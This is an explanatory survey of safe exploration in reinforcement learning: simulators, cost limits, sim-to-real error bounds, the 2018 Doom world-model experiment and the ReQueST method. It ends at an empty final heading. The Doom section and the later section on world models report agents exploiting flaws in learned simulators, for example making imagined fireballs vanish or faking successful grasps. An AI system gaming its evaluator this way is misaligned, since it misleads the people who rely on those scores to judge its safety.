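# Exploring danger in simulation and running only safe experiments in the real world

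## Why an agent would explore in simulation before it experiments in the world

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, say, or a program that runs a warehouse) learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some *state*, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next, such as a robot's position, speed and load. The agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives this standard formulation, called the Markov decision process. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Learning means finding a policy that collects more reward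 on average.

An agent has to explore, because if it only took the action it currently rated best, it would never discover a better one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that look less than ideal on present information but help the agent learn about its environment. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods don't distinguish safe experiments from dangerous ones. Epsilon-greedy exploration occasionally picks a random action, and R-max treats anything the agent hasn't tried as if it were excellent. This is tolerable in a video game, where the agent loses some points, but a robot helicopter that explores this way may crash into the ground.

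### Learning about harm by causing it

An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, illustrate the danger with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss. Nothing distinguishes the actions beforehand, so the agent can only guess. In the model that Liaw and Plaut study, the agent either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a policy it already has. Abstaining avoids the risk of catastrophe but reveals nothing about what committing would have brought, so an agent that never commits may be giving up a reward at every step. They prove that if every situation the agent meets is far from the ones it knows, no algorithm can guarantee that the agent's average shortfall against the best choice shrinks towards zero.

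Most theory of exploration avoids the problem by assuming *ergodicity*, which means that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so every mistake is recoverable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops that assumption. It considers agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. To have this guarantee, an agent has to keep trying everything. For the strongest form of the guarantee, the paper proves that any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to cause, provided the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself.

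The theorem describes what happens in the limit of infinite time, so it can't be used to predict when a particular robot will break. It also assumes that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and this is the assumption to challenge. An engineer who knows roughly how floors, wheels and motors behave can rule out nearly all of those environments. A simulator can give the agent that knowledge before it acts.

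### Putting a limit on harm

Somebody first has to write down what counts as harm. The usual device is a second number alongside the reward, the *cost*, which is zero at a harmless step and positive at a harmful one. A *cost limit* is the largest expected total cost that the designer allows. With $r$ for reward, $c$ for cost, $\pi$ for the policy and $d$ for the limit, the agent's problem becomes

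$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most the limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular ways to state the problem of safe learning. (Their version also discounts later steps, which makes no difference here.) A designer could instead subtract the cost from the reward and maximise the difference, but then a large enough reward would outweigh any amount of harm, which a separate limit prevents.

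The formula describes the policy that the agent ends up with, so a learning method could break the limit thousands of times before reaching that policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) states that safe exploration also requires the safety constraint to hold in every episode, including the early ones, when the agent knows least, although poor performance during learning is tolerable. The agent cannot simply calculate the left-hand side of the constraint, because the expectation depends on how the real environment responds, which the agent has yet to learn.

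### The two-stage design

A *simulator* is any model in which an agent can act without affecting the real environment. Engineers may write one from the equations of physics, or a learning algorithm may fit one to data. The learned kind is called a *world model*, and it predicts what follows from an action. An *imagined rollout* is a sequence of actions and the outcomes such a model predicts for them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world and try out actions in them, and to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which joined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop.

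Amodei and colleagues made an early case for using simulators to learn about danger in a short passage headed "Simulated Exploration". They argued that the more an agent explores in simulation, the fewer chances it has to cause a catastrophe. It might learn about danger there and then follow a more conservative exploration policy in the real world. But "it will probably always be necessary to do some real-world exploration," they wrote, since no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. They also raised the unsolved problem of how to update a policy safely when the simulated data are plentiful but slightly wrong and the real data are accurate but come from a different policy.

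In this design, the agent first explores freely in the simulator, where mistakes do no real harm. It then carries over to the real world what it has learned, such as a policy, an estimate of the harm an action would do, a list of hazards or a way of exploring. Next it proposes a *real experiment*, an action taken at least partly to learn from the outcome. The experiment should preferably have a high information gain, meaning that its result should resolve a lot of uncertainty. If the proposal passes an *approval rule*, the agent carries it out, and the result goes back into the simulator, making it a little more accurate for the next proposal.

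*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent robotics system in which a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) first practises in a rough simulation of a robot's workspace. The agent invents its own tasks, finds out where its programs fail and repairs them. It then starts real trials, carrying over a file of control routines and a written guide to their measured limits and known failures. It runs these trials one at a time. After each one, it replays the same program in the simulator and adjusts the simulator until the replay shows the behaviour that mattered in reality. It then tests several repairs in the corrected simulator and picks one for the next trial. With ten minutes of robot time per task, on jobs such as folding towels and scanning barcodes, the system succeeded in 26 of 30 real evaluation trials, compared with 3 for the best alternative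 method.

That is good evidence that a crude simulator plus a few real corrections can teach a robot a skill. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the 26 counts completed tasks, not avoided accidents. The approval rule is also informal. The coding agent looks at the simulated results, decides how far to trust them and chooses. A smaller case makes it easier to see what a stricter rule would have to handle.

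### A tray on a slippery floor

A hypothetical robot carries a tray of drinks across a room. Faster is better, and a spill carries a penalty of 1. In the robot's simulator, the tray tips at 2.0 m/s. The real floor is more slippery, so the wheels slip and catch, and the jolts tip the tray at 1.4 m/s. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists wrongly set physical parameters, including friction, as a basic source of the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how the simulator and the real environment behave. Some of these parameters are hard to measure, and some change over time. The resulting errors can also compound over a long simulated rollout, and a policy may do well in simulation by exploiting them. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that moving such a policy to a real robot can endanger people nearby.

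Suppose the approval rule is that a proposed run must not spill in simulation. The robot proposes 1.6 m/s, which is 20% below the simulated limit. The run passes, but the real tray tips over. A margin of more than 30% would have prevented this by keeping the speed under 1.4 m/s, but nobody could have known to require 30% rather than 20% without knowing the size of the gap between the simulated and real limits.

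Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, work out how far a rule of this kind can go wrong. Their operator manages many similar units, such as a retailer's stores, using a simulator fitted to past data, and runs experiments only while their simulated loss stays within a budget. The expected real loss can exceed that budget by at most the number of units tested times a term proportional to the simulator's errors at the actions tried. If the simulator is correct, the expected real loss stays within the budget. The tray robot's simulator is wrong about the run at 1.6 m/s, where the simulated loss is zero but the real robot would lose a tray of drinks.

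Now let the robot propose a run at 0.8 m/s and measure how much the tray wobbles. To put numbers on it, say that the wobble grows with the square of the speed and that the tray tips when it reaches 10 degrees. The simulator, with its limit of 2.0 m/s, then predicts a wobble of 1.6 degrees at 0.8 m/s. The real reading is 3.3 degrees. The robot lowers the friction in the simulator until the simulated tray wobbles by 3.3 degrees as well, and reads off the new tipping speed:

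$$0.8 \times \sqrt{10/3.3} \approx 1.4 \text{ m/s}.$$

The robot has estimated the limit without going near it or spilling anything. If the sensor is accurate to within 0.3 degrees, the true limit is between about 1.33 and 1.46 m/s, so a careful rule would allow the next run at 1.3 m/s but not at 1.4.

The slow run works because the same hidden quantity, the friction, affects both the harmless wobble and the harmful spill. Parikh and colleagues generalize this. When a hidden cause affects the outcomes of many actions, and the operator knows how each action's outcome depends on it, the outcomes of the actions already in use can be enough to identify the cause and predict the outcomes of actions nobody has tried.

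The argument depends heavily on "knows how each action responds", and so does the tray example. The measurement corrected one number, but the square law came from the simulator and the robot never tested it. Had the simulator assumed that wobble grows in proportion to speed, it would have predicted 4 degrees at 0.8 m/s. The reading of 3.3 degrees would then have been lower than predicted, the revised tipping speed would have been 2.4 m/s, and the run at 1.6 m/s would have been judged safe.

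### Danger that leaves no trace

Behind all of this lies an assumption, that danger leaves traces in safe data. The literature states it in several forms. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call it impossible to keep every visited state safe without prior knowledge of the quantity that determines safety, for instance if that quantity can jump. They assume instead that it changes smoothly, by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states. If the agent has established that the safety measure at a state $s'$ is at least $l(s')$, and the measure must stay above a threshold $h$, then it may count a new state $s$ as safe whenever

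$$l(s') - L \cdot d(s, s') \ge h,$$

where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two. Starting from a few states that somebody has vouched for, the agent works outwards, and each measurement may bring new states within the rule. Liaw and Plaut make the same sort of assumption, that similar inputs bring similar rewards. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, reach it from another side: they let the agent's uncertainty about different states be correlated, because learning about an action before taking it is critical for safety, and an agent that treats every state as unrelated to the rest can never do so.

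Some hazards break the assumption that safe runs give warning of dangerous ones. Suppose a magnetic catch holds the tray rigid up to 1.4 m/s and releases it above that speed. The tray doesn't wobble at 0.8 m/s or at 1.3 m/s. A thousand slow runs would teach the robot nothing about the catch, but would make it more confident that the tray is stable.

Parikh and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss from testing whether the outcomes of untried actions have changed. If two worlds differ only in what happens at actions the current policy never takes, they produce identical records until the agent takes one of those actions, so no analysis of the records can tell them apart. Suppose the operator wants a test that raises a false alarm with probability at most $\alpha$ and misses a real change with probability at most $\beta$. If nothing has changed and each trial of an untried action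 loses at least $p$, the test has an expected loss of at least $p(1-\alpha-\beta)$. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, this bound is 85% of $p$. An operator can choose to accept a loss of a few unsold drinks in a vending machine, the case Parikh and colleagues simulate, but when the loss is a crash, the only acceptable source of the information is prior knowledge, such as a simulator whose makers knew about the danger.

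### Three meanings of "safe"

Unless a source sets a stricter standard, a *safe intervention* is a real action or policy whose expected cost is within the cost limit. Because expected cost is an average, policies with the same expected cost can differ in how often they lead to unsafe steps. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1. One policy takes one unsafe step in every second run, while another takes 50 unsafe steps in one run out of 100 and none in the other 99. Both have an expected cost of 0.5 per run, but the chance of any unsafe step in a given run is 50% under the first policy and 1% under the second.

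A designer who wants to limit the chance of anything going wrong at all can use what Wachi and colleagues call a joint chance constraint, which keeps the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the run below a set level. This is harder to work with than a limit on a sum, so researchers often replace it with a cautious approximation. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so holding the expected number to 0.01 also holds the probability to 1%. Holding the probability to 1% does not hold the expected number to 0.01, as the policy with 50 bad steps shows. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic limit without being equivalent to it, and they extend a training method to cover both. They tried it on a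 humanoid robot and on a small drone that had to fly between waypoints without colliding.

Safety can also mean reversibility. Moldovan and Abbeel count an exploration policy as safe if, whenever somebody calls off the experiment, the agent can still return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. Their example is a novice flying a radio-controlled helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground, sets it down, and stays low enough that cutting the power would still land it. Safety in this sense is a property of a whole policy rather than of single states or actions, because the same action can be part of one plan that returns the agent to its start and another that doesn't. Turchetta and colleagues require both that a state be above the safety threshold and that there be a safe route back from it.

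The tray robot shows how the meanings of "safe" differ. A spilled drink is minor and easy to mop up, so a limit on expected cost suits it, and an occasional spill may be acceptable in exchange for faster service. For a collision with a guest, the sensible limit is on the probability that it happens even once. The robot can also get stuck without spilling anything or hitting anyone, if it rolls gently down a ramp too steep for it to climb back up.

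## Policies that exploit errors in the simulator: the 2018 Doom experiment

The tray robot spilled its drinks partly by chance, because it happened to propose a speed between the real limit and the simulated one. An agent trained in a simulator encounters such errors more often than chance would suggest, because training favours policies that score well. A policy can score well by doing the task well or by reaching situations where the simulator's errors raise its score.

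The best-known early case comes from the video game Doom. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of the game, then ran it in the actual game. Schmidhuber had proposed a similar design in 1990, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the 2018 paper with first making it work at scale from raw images.

### Training inside an imagined game

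The scenario, Take Cover, puts the player at one end of a room and monsters at the other. The monsters shoot fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 consecutive runs is above 750. The score measures both performance and safety, because the only harm is dying and the player's only goal is to avoid it.

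The system has three parts. An *image encoder* compresses each 64-by-64-pixel frame of the game into 64 numbers. A *recurrent predictor*, a neural network that updates its memory at every step, takes those numbers and the player's action and outputs a probability distribution over the next frame's numbers, along with the probability that the player is about to die. A *controller* chooses the action by computing a weighted sum of the encoder's 64 numbers and the predictor's 1,024 memory values. It has only 1,088 adjustable weights, while the encoder and predictor together have about 6 million parameters.

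Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs in which the player moved at random, and trained the encoder and the predictor on these recordings. They then trained the controller entirely in imagined rollouts, without using the real game. To produce a rollout, they drew the next frame's numbers at random from the predictor's distribution, fed them back in as the current frame, and repeated this until the predicted probability of death rose above 50%. An evolutionary algorithm improved the controller. In each generation, it scored 64 variants by their average survival time over 16 rollouts and built the next generation around the best ones.

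The trained policy then played the real game without further changes. There was no approval rule, and none was needed because dying in Doom causes no real harm.

### Monsters that never fire

In the initial experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting any fireballs in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The evolutionary algorithm rewarded only survival, and in the imagined game these movements prolonged survival just as dodging did.

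Ha and Schmidhuber gave two reasons why such tricks are easy to find. First, the predictor only approximates the game, and it usually goes wrong in situations unlike its training data, which a policy can visit during training. Second, the controller can read the predictor's memory, as if a player could look inside the game engine instead of watching the screen, so it can learn which movements push that memory into a favourable state. Removing this access would have hurt performance. In a car-racing task in the same paper, adding the memory to the encoder's output raised the controller's average score from 632 to 906.

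Researchers now call this *model exploitation*. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the term became established after the Doom paper and a 2019 paper by Michael Janner and colleagues, though people had written about controllers "exploiting" a model's weaknesses since at least 1996.

### Making the imagined game noisier

The predictor outputs several possible outcomes for the next frame, such as a monster firing or holding its fire, each with its own probability. The simulator then draws one of them, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the draw almost always gives the most likely outcome. At 1, it follows the probabilities that the predictor learned, and above 1, unlikely outcomes come up more often than those probabilities imply.

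Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the real game. The scores are average steps survived, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
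| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best score on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the player does, because the simulator never samples a switch from waiting to shooting. A controller trained there scores close to the maximum in simulation but dies after an average of 193 steps in the real game, sooner than a player who moves at random. No training method could have done better in this simulator, because it no longer contained the danger.

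More noise makes the fireball trick unreliable, because the trick depends on the predictor responding in one particular way. The real score peaks at a temperature of 1.15, where the controller survives longer in the real game than in the imagined one because the simulator now overstates the danger. This pessimism is crude, since the noise increases everywhere, including where the predictor is accurate. At 1.30 the imagined game is so erratic that the controller learns less, and its average real score drops to 753 steps. But its scores also vary far less. One standard deviation below the average is 614 steps at 1.30 and only 536 at 1.15, so a designer who mainly wanted to avoid early deaths might prefer the higher temperature.

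The imagined scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, so an engineer who relied on them would have picked the controller trained at 0.1, which did worst of the five in the real game. Tuning the temperature therefore required running all five there, and two did worse than random play. With a robot, those two trials could have caused accidents.

### How small errors add up

Even a policy that exploits nothing can have a real cost far from its simulated one, because errors compound over a run. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, prove a version of a standard bound on the difference, which goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002. (Their own method certifies policies with real data, so its guarantee does not depend on the simulator's quality.)

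Let each step cost at most $c$, and let a *discount* $g$, slightly below 1, shrink the weight of later steps, so that the cost at step $t$ counts $g^t$ times. The total cost can then be at most $c/(1-g)$. Let $e_0$ be the gap between the real and simulated starting states, and let $e$ be the average gap between the real and simulated next states, over the situations that the policy visits in simulation. Both are gaps in probability: if the gap is 0.001, the real and simulated probabilities of any event differ by at most 0.001. The true total cost $C$ and the simulated total cost $\tilde{C}$ then satisfy

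$$|C - \tilde{C}| \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-g}\left(e_0 + \frac{g\,e}{1-g}\right).$$

With $c = 1$, $g = 0.99$, $e_0 = 0$ and $e = 0.001$, the right-hand side is

$$100 \times \left(0 + \frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.01}\right) = 9.9,$$

out of a possible total of 100. If the cost limit were 5, a policy with a simulated cost of 1 could really cost 10.9.

A discount of 0.99 makes a run count as if it lasted about 100 steps. At each step, the real and simulated runs can diverge with a probability of 0.001, and once they have diverged, they can differ by 1 on each of the roughly 100 steps that still count. Multiplying 100 by 0.001 by 100 gives a bound of about 10. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound grows with the square of the run's length. With a discount of 0.9, which corresponds to about 10 steps, the same one-step error gives a bound of only 0.09 out of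 a possible 10.

This is a worst case. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that if the one-step error is at most 0.001 in every state, the difference can reach 9.0 but no more, which is slightly below the standard bound of 9.9. The paper gives a pair of environments that reaches this limit. Restated in terms of cost, they are like a leaking pipe and a simulation of it. The real leak never stops and costs 1 at every step, for a total of 100. In the simulator, the leak has a one in a thousand chance at each step of sealing itself for good, and the total is 91. Most errors do less damage, because some make the simulated cost too high and others too low, or because the wrong state costs about as much as the right one. The standard bound also becomes useless as errors grow. For a one-step error of 0.02 it is 198, though the total can't exceed 100.

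The bound limits the size of the difference but not its direction, so it alone gives no reason to expect simulated risk to be too low. However, the error $e$ is an average over the situations that one particular policy visits, so a predictor can have tiny errors on recordings of random play and large ones in the situations reached by a controller that has learned to make fireballs vanish.

### Why selection favours errors

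Suppose an engineer has 100 policies, each with a true expected cost of 3 against a limit of 2, so that none of them is safe. The simulator's estimate of each cost has an independent, normally distributed error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. For any single policy, the chance that the estimate falls below 2 is 2.3%. But the engineer picks the policy with the lowest estimate, and the lowest of 100 such estimates lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the true value:

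$$3 - 2.5 \times 0.5 \approx 1.75.$$

The chance that at least one of the hundred policies passes is 90%, so the engineer will probably approve an unsafe one. The estimate that the engineer acts on is nearly always too low, even though no individual estimate is biased towards optimism.

The remedy depends on where the error comes from. If it comes from running too few rollouts, the engineer can test the winner again on fresh ones, and its estimated cost will go back up to around 3. Ha and Schmidhuber did this with their best Doom controller, testing it on 1,024 rollouts instead of the 16 used to score it in training. If the simulator itself is wrong, fresh rollouts repeat the error. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, the monsters would still not shoot, however many rollouts the engineer ran.

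The example of the hundred policies is unrealistic in two ways, one that overstates the risk and one that understates it. Similar policies tend to share their errors, so 100 variants of one controller offer fewer independent chances of a lucky estimate. But a training algorithm builds each generation of policies on the last one's winners, so if an error helped them win, the next generation will exploit it more thoroughly. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore calls training or searching for a policy inside a model the most stringent test of the model's reliability, one that can expose errors that a comparison with recordings misses. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) turns this into a training method by pitting the simulator against a policy that seeks the largest gap between the policy's real and simulated value.

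*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that even a very good model can be exploited, at least in environments with finitely many states and actions where a policy may mix its actions in any proportion. Unless the model's ranking of all policies matches their real ranking exactly, or it rates them all the same, it will put some pair of policies in the wrong order. This is true even among near-optimal policies. The wrong order may be harmless if the two policies are almost equally good, and the paper also proves a bound on how bad the reversal can be. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the simulated and real rankings can't contradict each other by a margin of more than about 10,000 times the largest one-step error. For an error of 0.001 that is 10, about the same as the worst case for a single policy.

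### Where the model has no data

Recent work measures how inaccurate a model's predictions become when a policy reaches situations missing from the model's training data. Much of it concerns robot arms controlled by *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. A video model replaces the Doom predictor and generates the frames that should follow each movement. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a case where the video model depicts a successful grasp but the real robot misses. A policy trained on such footage learns to make the video model show success, whether or not the real robot would succeed.

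Jiang and colleagues compared training methods on a set of long tasks, using an engineered simulator in place of the real environment. The policy started with a success rate of 13.8%. An earlier method that treats the video model as a faithful replacement for the environment left the rate unchanged, while their method raised it to 35.8% with the same number of trajectories from the environment. Their method starts some imagined rollouts close to the critical moment, so that errors have less time to compound, and partway through training it retrains the video model on runs of the improved policy. Some of the gain may be due to their better video model. The earlier method did help on the other task sets, so imagined training can be useful without these controls.

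Short horizons seem to help elsewhere too. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests this is because the agent plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

Some world models overestimate how often policies succeed, even before any policy has trained in them. *DreamTrue* (2026) fed world models the movements of four existing robot policies and compared the predicted success rates with those in an engineered simulator. The baseline model's predictions were too high, especially for policies that usually failed, because it turned failed grasps into completed tasks. *DreamTrue*'s own model cut the average error in the predicted success rate from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. The baseline's errors would be especially harmful in an approval rule, which should reject the policies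 that fail most.

One test found no false successes. *Rollback* (2026) replayed the movements from eight failed attempts by a real robot in its world model, five times each, and none of the 40 replays ended in an imagined success. The prediction error still grew by a factor of 1.74 between the first and last quarters of the rollouts. The model had trained on those same episodes, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

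A single simulator error can redirect a policy. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a language model simulates a text adventure game. When the agent tried dancing in a closet, the simulated game replied that dancing wasn't possible there but still awarded ten points. The agent concluded that amusing actions earn points, and this belief shaped its later actions.

One remedy is to detect where the model's predictions become unreliable. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) train several small predictors on the same data and use their disagreement to measure the model's uncertainty, much as some robot safety filters do to spot unfamiliar states. They discard an imagined rollout if too many of its steps show unusually high disagreement. They also reward the agent for exploring where the predictors disagree, which provides data on situations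 the model doesn't yet predict well. In a driving simulator, this raised the average reward to 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, the widely used method it builds on. But crash intensity also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064. The car drove 28% further, which may explain the increase, but these results don't show that better imagined data made the driving safer. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes how strict such a filter should be as an open question, because a strict filter discards useful experience while a loose one lets in states that the model can't predict.

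A model's data is also likely to have gaps where the hazards are. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training set. The Doom data contained many failures. Random players died after about 210 steps on average, so nearly all of the 10,000 recordings must have ended in a death, yet the controller still found a way to stop the simulated monsters from attacking. A delivery robot's logs might contain far fewer failures, perhaps two collisions and a million uneventful trips.

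## Learning what is unsafe from imagined behaviour: ReQueST

In the Doom experiment, the harm was easy to define because the only thing to avoid was dying. For many tasks nobody can list everything the agent should avoid, but a person may still recognise bad behaviour, such as bad driving, on sight. Usually the agent acts and the person rates the result, so the agent must drive into a ditch before the person can tell it that doing so is bad. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed that the person rate imagined behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), is meant for an agent that starts without knowing how the environment works, what the person wants or which states are unsafe.

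### Labelling behaviour that never happened

The method starts from recordings of real behaviour, such as the runs of a policy that acts at random. A world model trained on these recordings gives a probability to any *trajectory* $\tau$, a sequence of states $s$ and actions $a$:

$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

A trajectory is likely if it starts somewhere plausible and every state follows plausibly from the one before. An optimiser uses the model to compose hypothetical trajectories, and the person labels each step in them as good, neutral or unsafe. Four neural networks then learn to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed reward, and the predicted reward of a step is the average of these rewards, weighted by the probabilities $p$ that the four networks give on average:

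$$\hat R = p(\text{good})\,R_{\text{good}} + p(\text{neutral})\,R_{\text{neutral}} + p(\text{unsafe})\,R_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

The optimiser generates new trajectories with the improved reward model, the person labels those too, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. An agent acts in the real environment only after this process ends. It uses *model predictive control*, meaning it uses the world model to search for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total reward, carries out the beginning of that sequence, and plans again from there.

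The agent is therefore approved to run once the person is satisfied with the reward model. Reddy and colleagues suggest stopping when the behaviour that the model rates best and worst looks right to the person, and when the cases on which the networks still disagree are hard for the person too. Once the agent is running, nothing checks its individual actions, and there is no separate limit on unsafe steps. An unsafe step only lowers the total reward. In Car Racing, a video game about covering as much track as possible, a new patch of road earned 10 and a step off the road lost 1, so one new patch outweighed nine steps off the road.

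### Choosing what to imagine

Labelling takes time, and random samples from a world model may rarely show anything informative. ReQueST therefore generates a separate trajectory for each of four aims. The examples in the table come from Car Racing.

| Aim | Purpose | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest uncertainty | To get labels that are likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
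| Highest predicted reward | To find behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Lowest predicted reward | To add examples of unsafe states, which are otherwise rare | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Greatest novelty | To cover varied behaviour, especially early on, when uncertainty estimates are poor | The car stays still, because it is nearly always moving in the recordings |

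Uncertainty here means disagreement among the four networks. Take a navigation task in which a good step earns 1 and an unsafe one loses 10. If two networks give a step a probability of 1 of being good and the other two give it a probability of 1 of being unsafe, the predicted reward is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-10) = -4.5$. If all four give each outcome a probability of 0.5, the predicted reward is the same. But Reddy and colleagues measure how far each network's prediction lies from the average prediction (using the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which gives 0.69 in the first case and 0 in the second. The first case is more useful to label, since the label will prove two of the networks wrong. The deployed planner uses only the average prediction and applies no penalty where the networks disagree.

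Left to pursue an aim $J$ alone, the optimiser could produce nonsense, much as the Doom controller found movements that only worked in an imperfect model. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. Suppose a strange clip scores 0.6 on the aim and has a log-likelihood of −20, while an ordinary clip scores 0.2 and has a log-likelihood of −5. With $\lambda = 0$ the optimiser picks the strange clip. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the totals are −1.4 and −0.3, and it picks the ordinary one. If $\lambda$ is too low, the person may see clips that they can't interpret, or situations that will never arise. If it is too high, the clips stay close to what the recordings already contain and reveal little.

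The best setting varied by task. In Car Racing, requiring every frame to follow from the world model's own prediction ($\lambda = \infty$) worked best. An intermediate value was best for recognising handwritten digits, and zero was best for navigation.

### Three experiments with simulated labellers

In the 2019 experiments, a program with access to the correct answers did the labelling instead of a person, so the results show how the method works with a reliable and tireless labeller. The comparison methods gathered trajectories by acting in the training environment, either at random or by following the policy that the current reward model rated best.

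The digit task involves no danger. It tests whether invented queries help when the agent will face situations absent from its training environment. That environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better than sampling queries from the training environment, because it could generate images of the missing digits and request labels for them.

In the navigation task, an agent moves around a square map with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. It trains from the lower left and is tested from the upper right, so it must get around the trap. The comparison methods hardly ever went near the trap in training, so they never got a label for it. Their reward models detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the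 trap. However, Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, report that the agent succeeded in only about 60% to 80% of runs. In the rest, it reached neither the goal nor the trap.

In the same task, queries exposed an error in the reward model before any agent acted on it. The model started from a few demonstrations that led up and to the right into the goal, and it extrapolated that going further in that direction would earn even more reward. The first queries for high predicted reward therefore landed in the upper right corner, beyond the goal. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error.

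Car Racing tests whether the method works with images. ReQueST's average reward peaked near 1,700, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. Dropping the queries for low predicted reward lowered performance the most, because the reward model was then trained on few examples of driving off the road.

ReQueST's advantage in the digit and navigation tasks came from the mismatch between the training and test environments. When Reddy and colleagues tested the reward models in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, and sometimes worse. Real experience is more useful than imagined experience when it covers the situations that matter.

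### Who meets the danger first?

The main objection to ReQueST is that it avoids unsafe states while the person is labelling, but the recordings used to train its world model may come from a random policy that repeatedly drove onto the grass. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, describe the general conflict: learning an accurate world model requires encountering potentially unsafe states, while avoiding them perfectly requires complete knowledge of the hazards beforehand.

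Reddy and colleagues had two replies. The first is that the same world model can be used for any number of later tasks, so a fixed number of unsafe visits is enough for all of them. That is reasonable when a visit does little harm, as on the grass beside a racetrack, but it doesn't help a robot that the first visit would destroy. The second is that the model could learn from safe expert demonstrations or records of past failures instead.

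None of the 2019 experiments tested whether safe recordings would be enough. The digit model had trained on images of all ten digits, including those missing from the training environment. In Car Racing, the recordings came from random driving. The navigation experiment didn't use a learned world model, though its result looks like the best evidence that an agent can learn about a danger without encountering it. The researchers wrote the rules of movement by hand, and each query was a single jump from the starting point to any position on the map, including jumps too long for the real agent. In effect, the labeller judged one position after another until the program had found the trap.

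That result does show that the model only has to depict a situation, while a person supplies the knowledge that it is dangerous. This helps with the objection only if a model trained on safe behaviour can depict enough of the danger for a person to recognise it.

### Safe recordings in a 3D world

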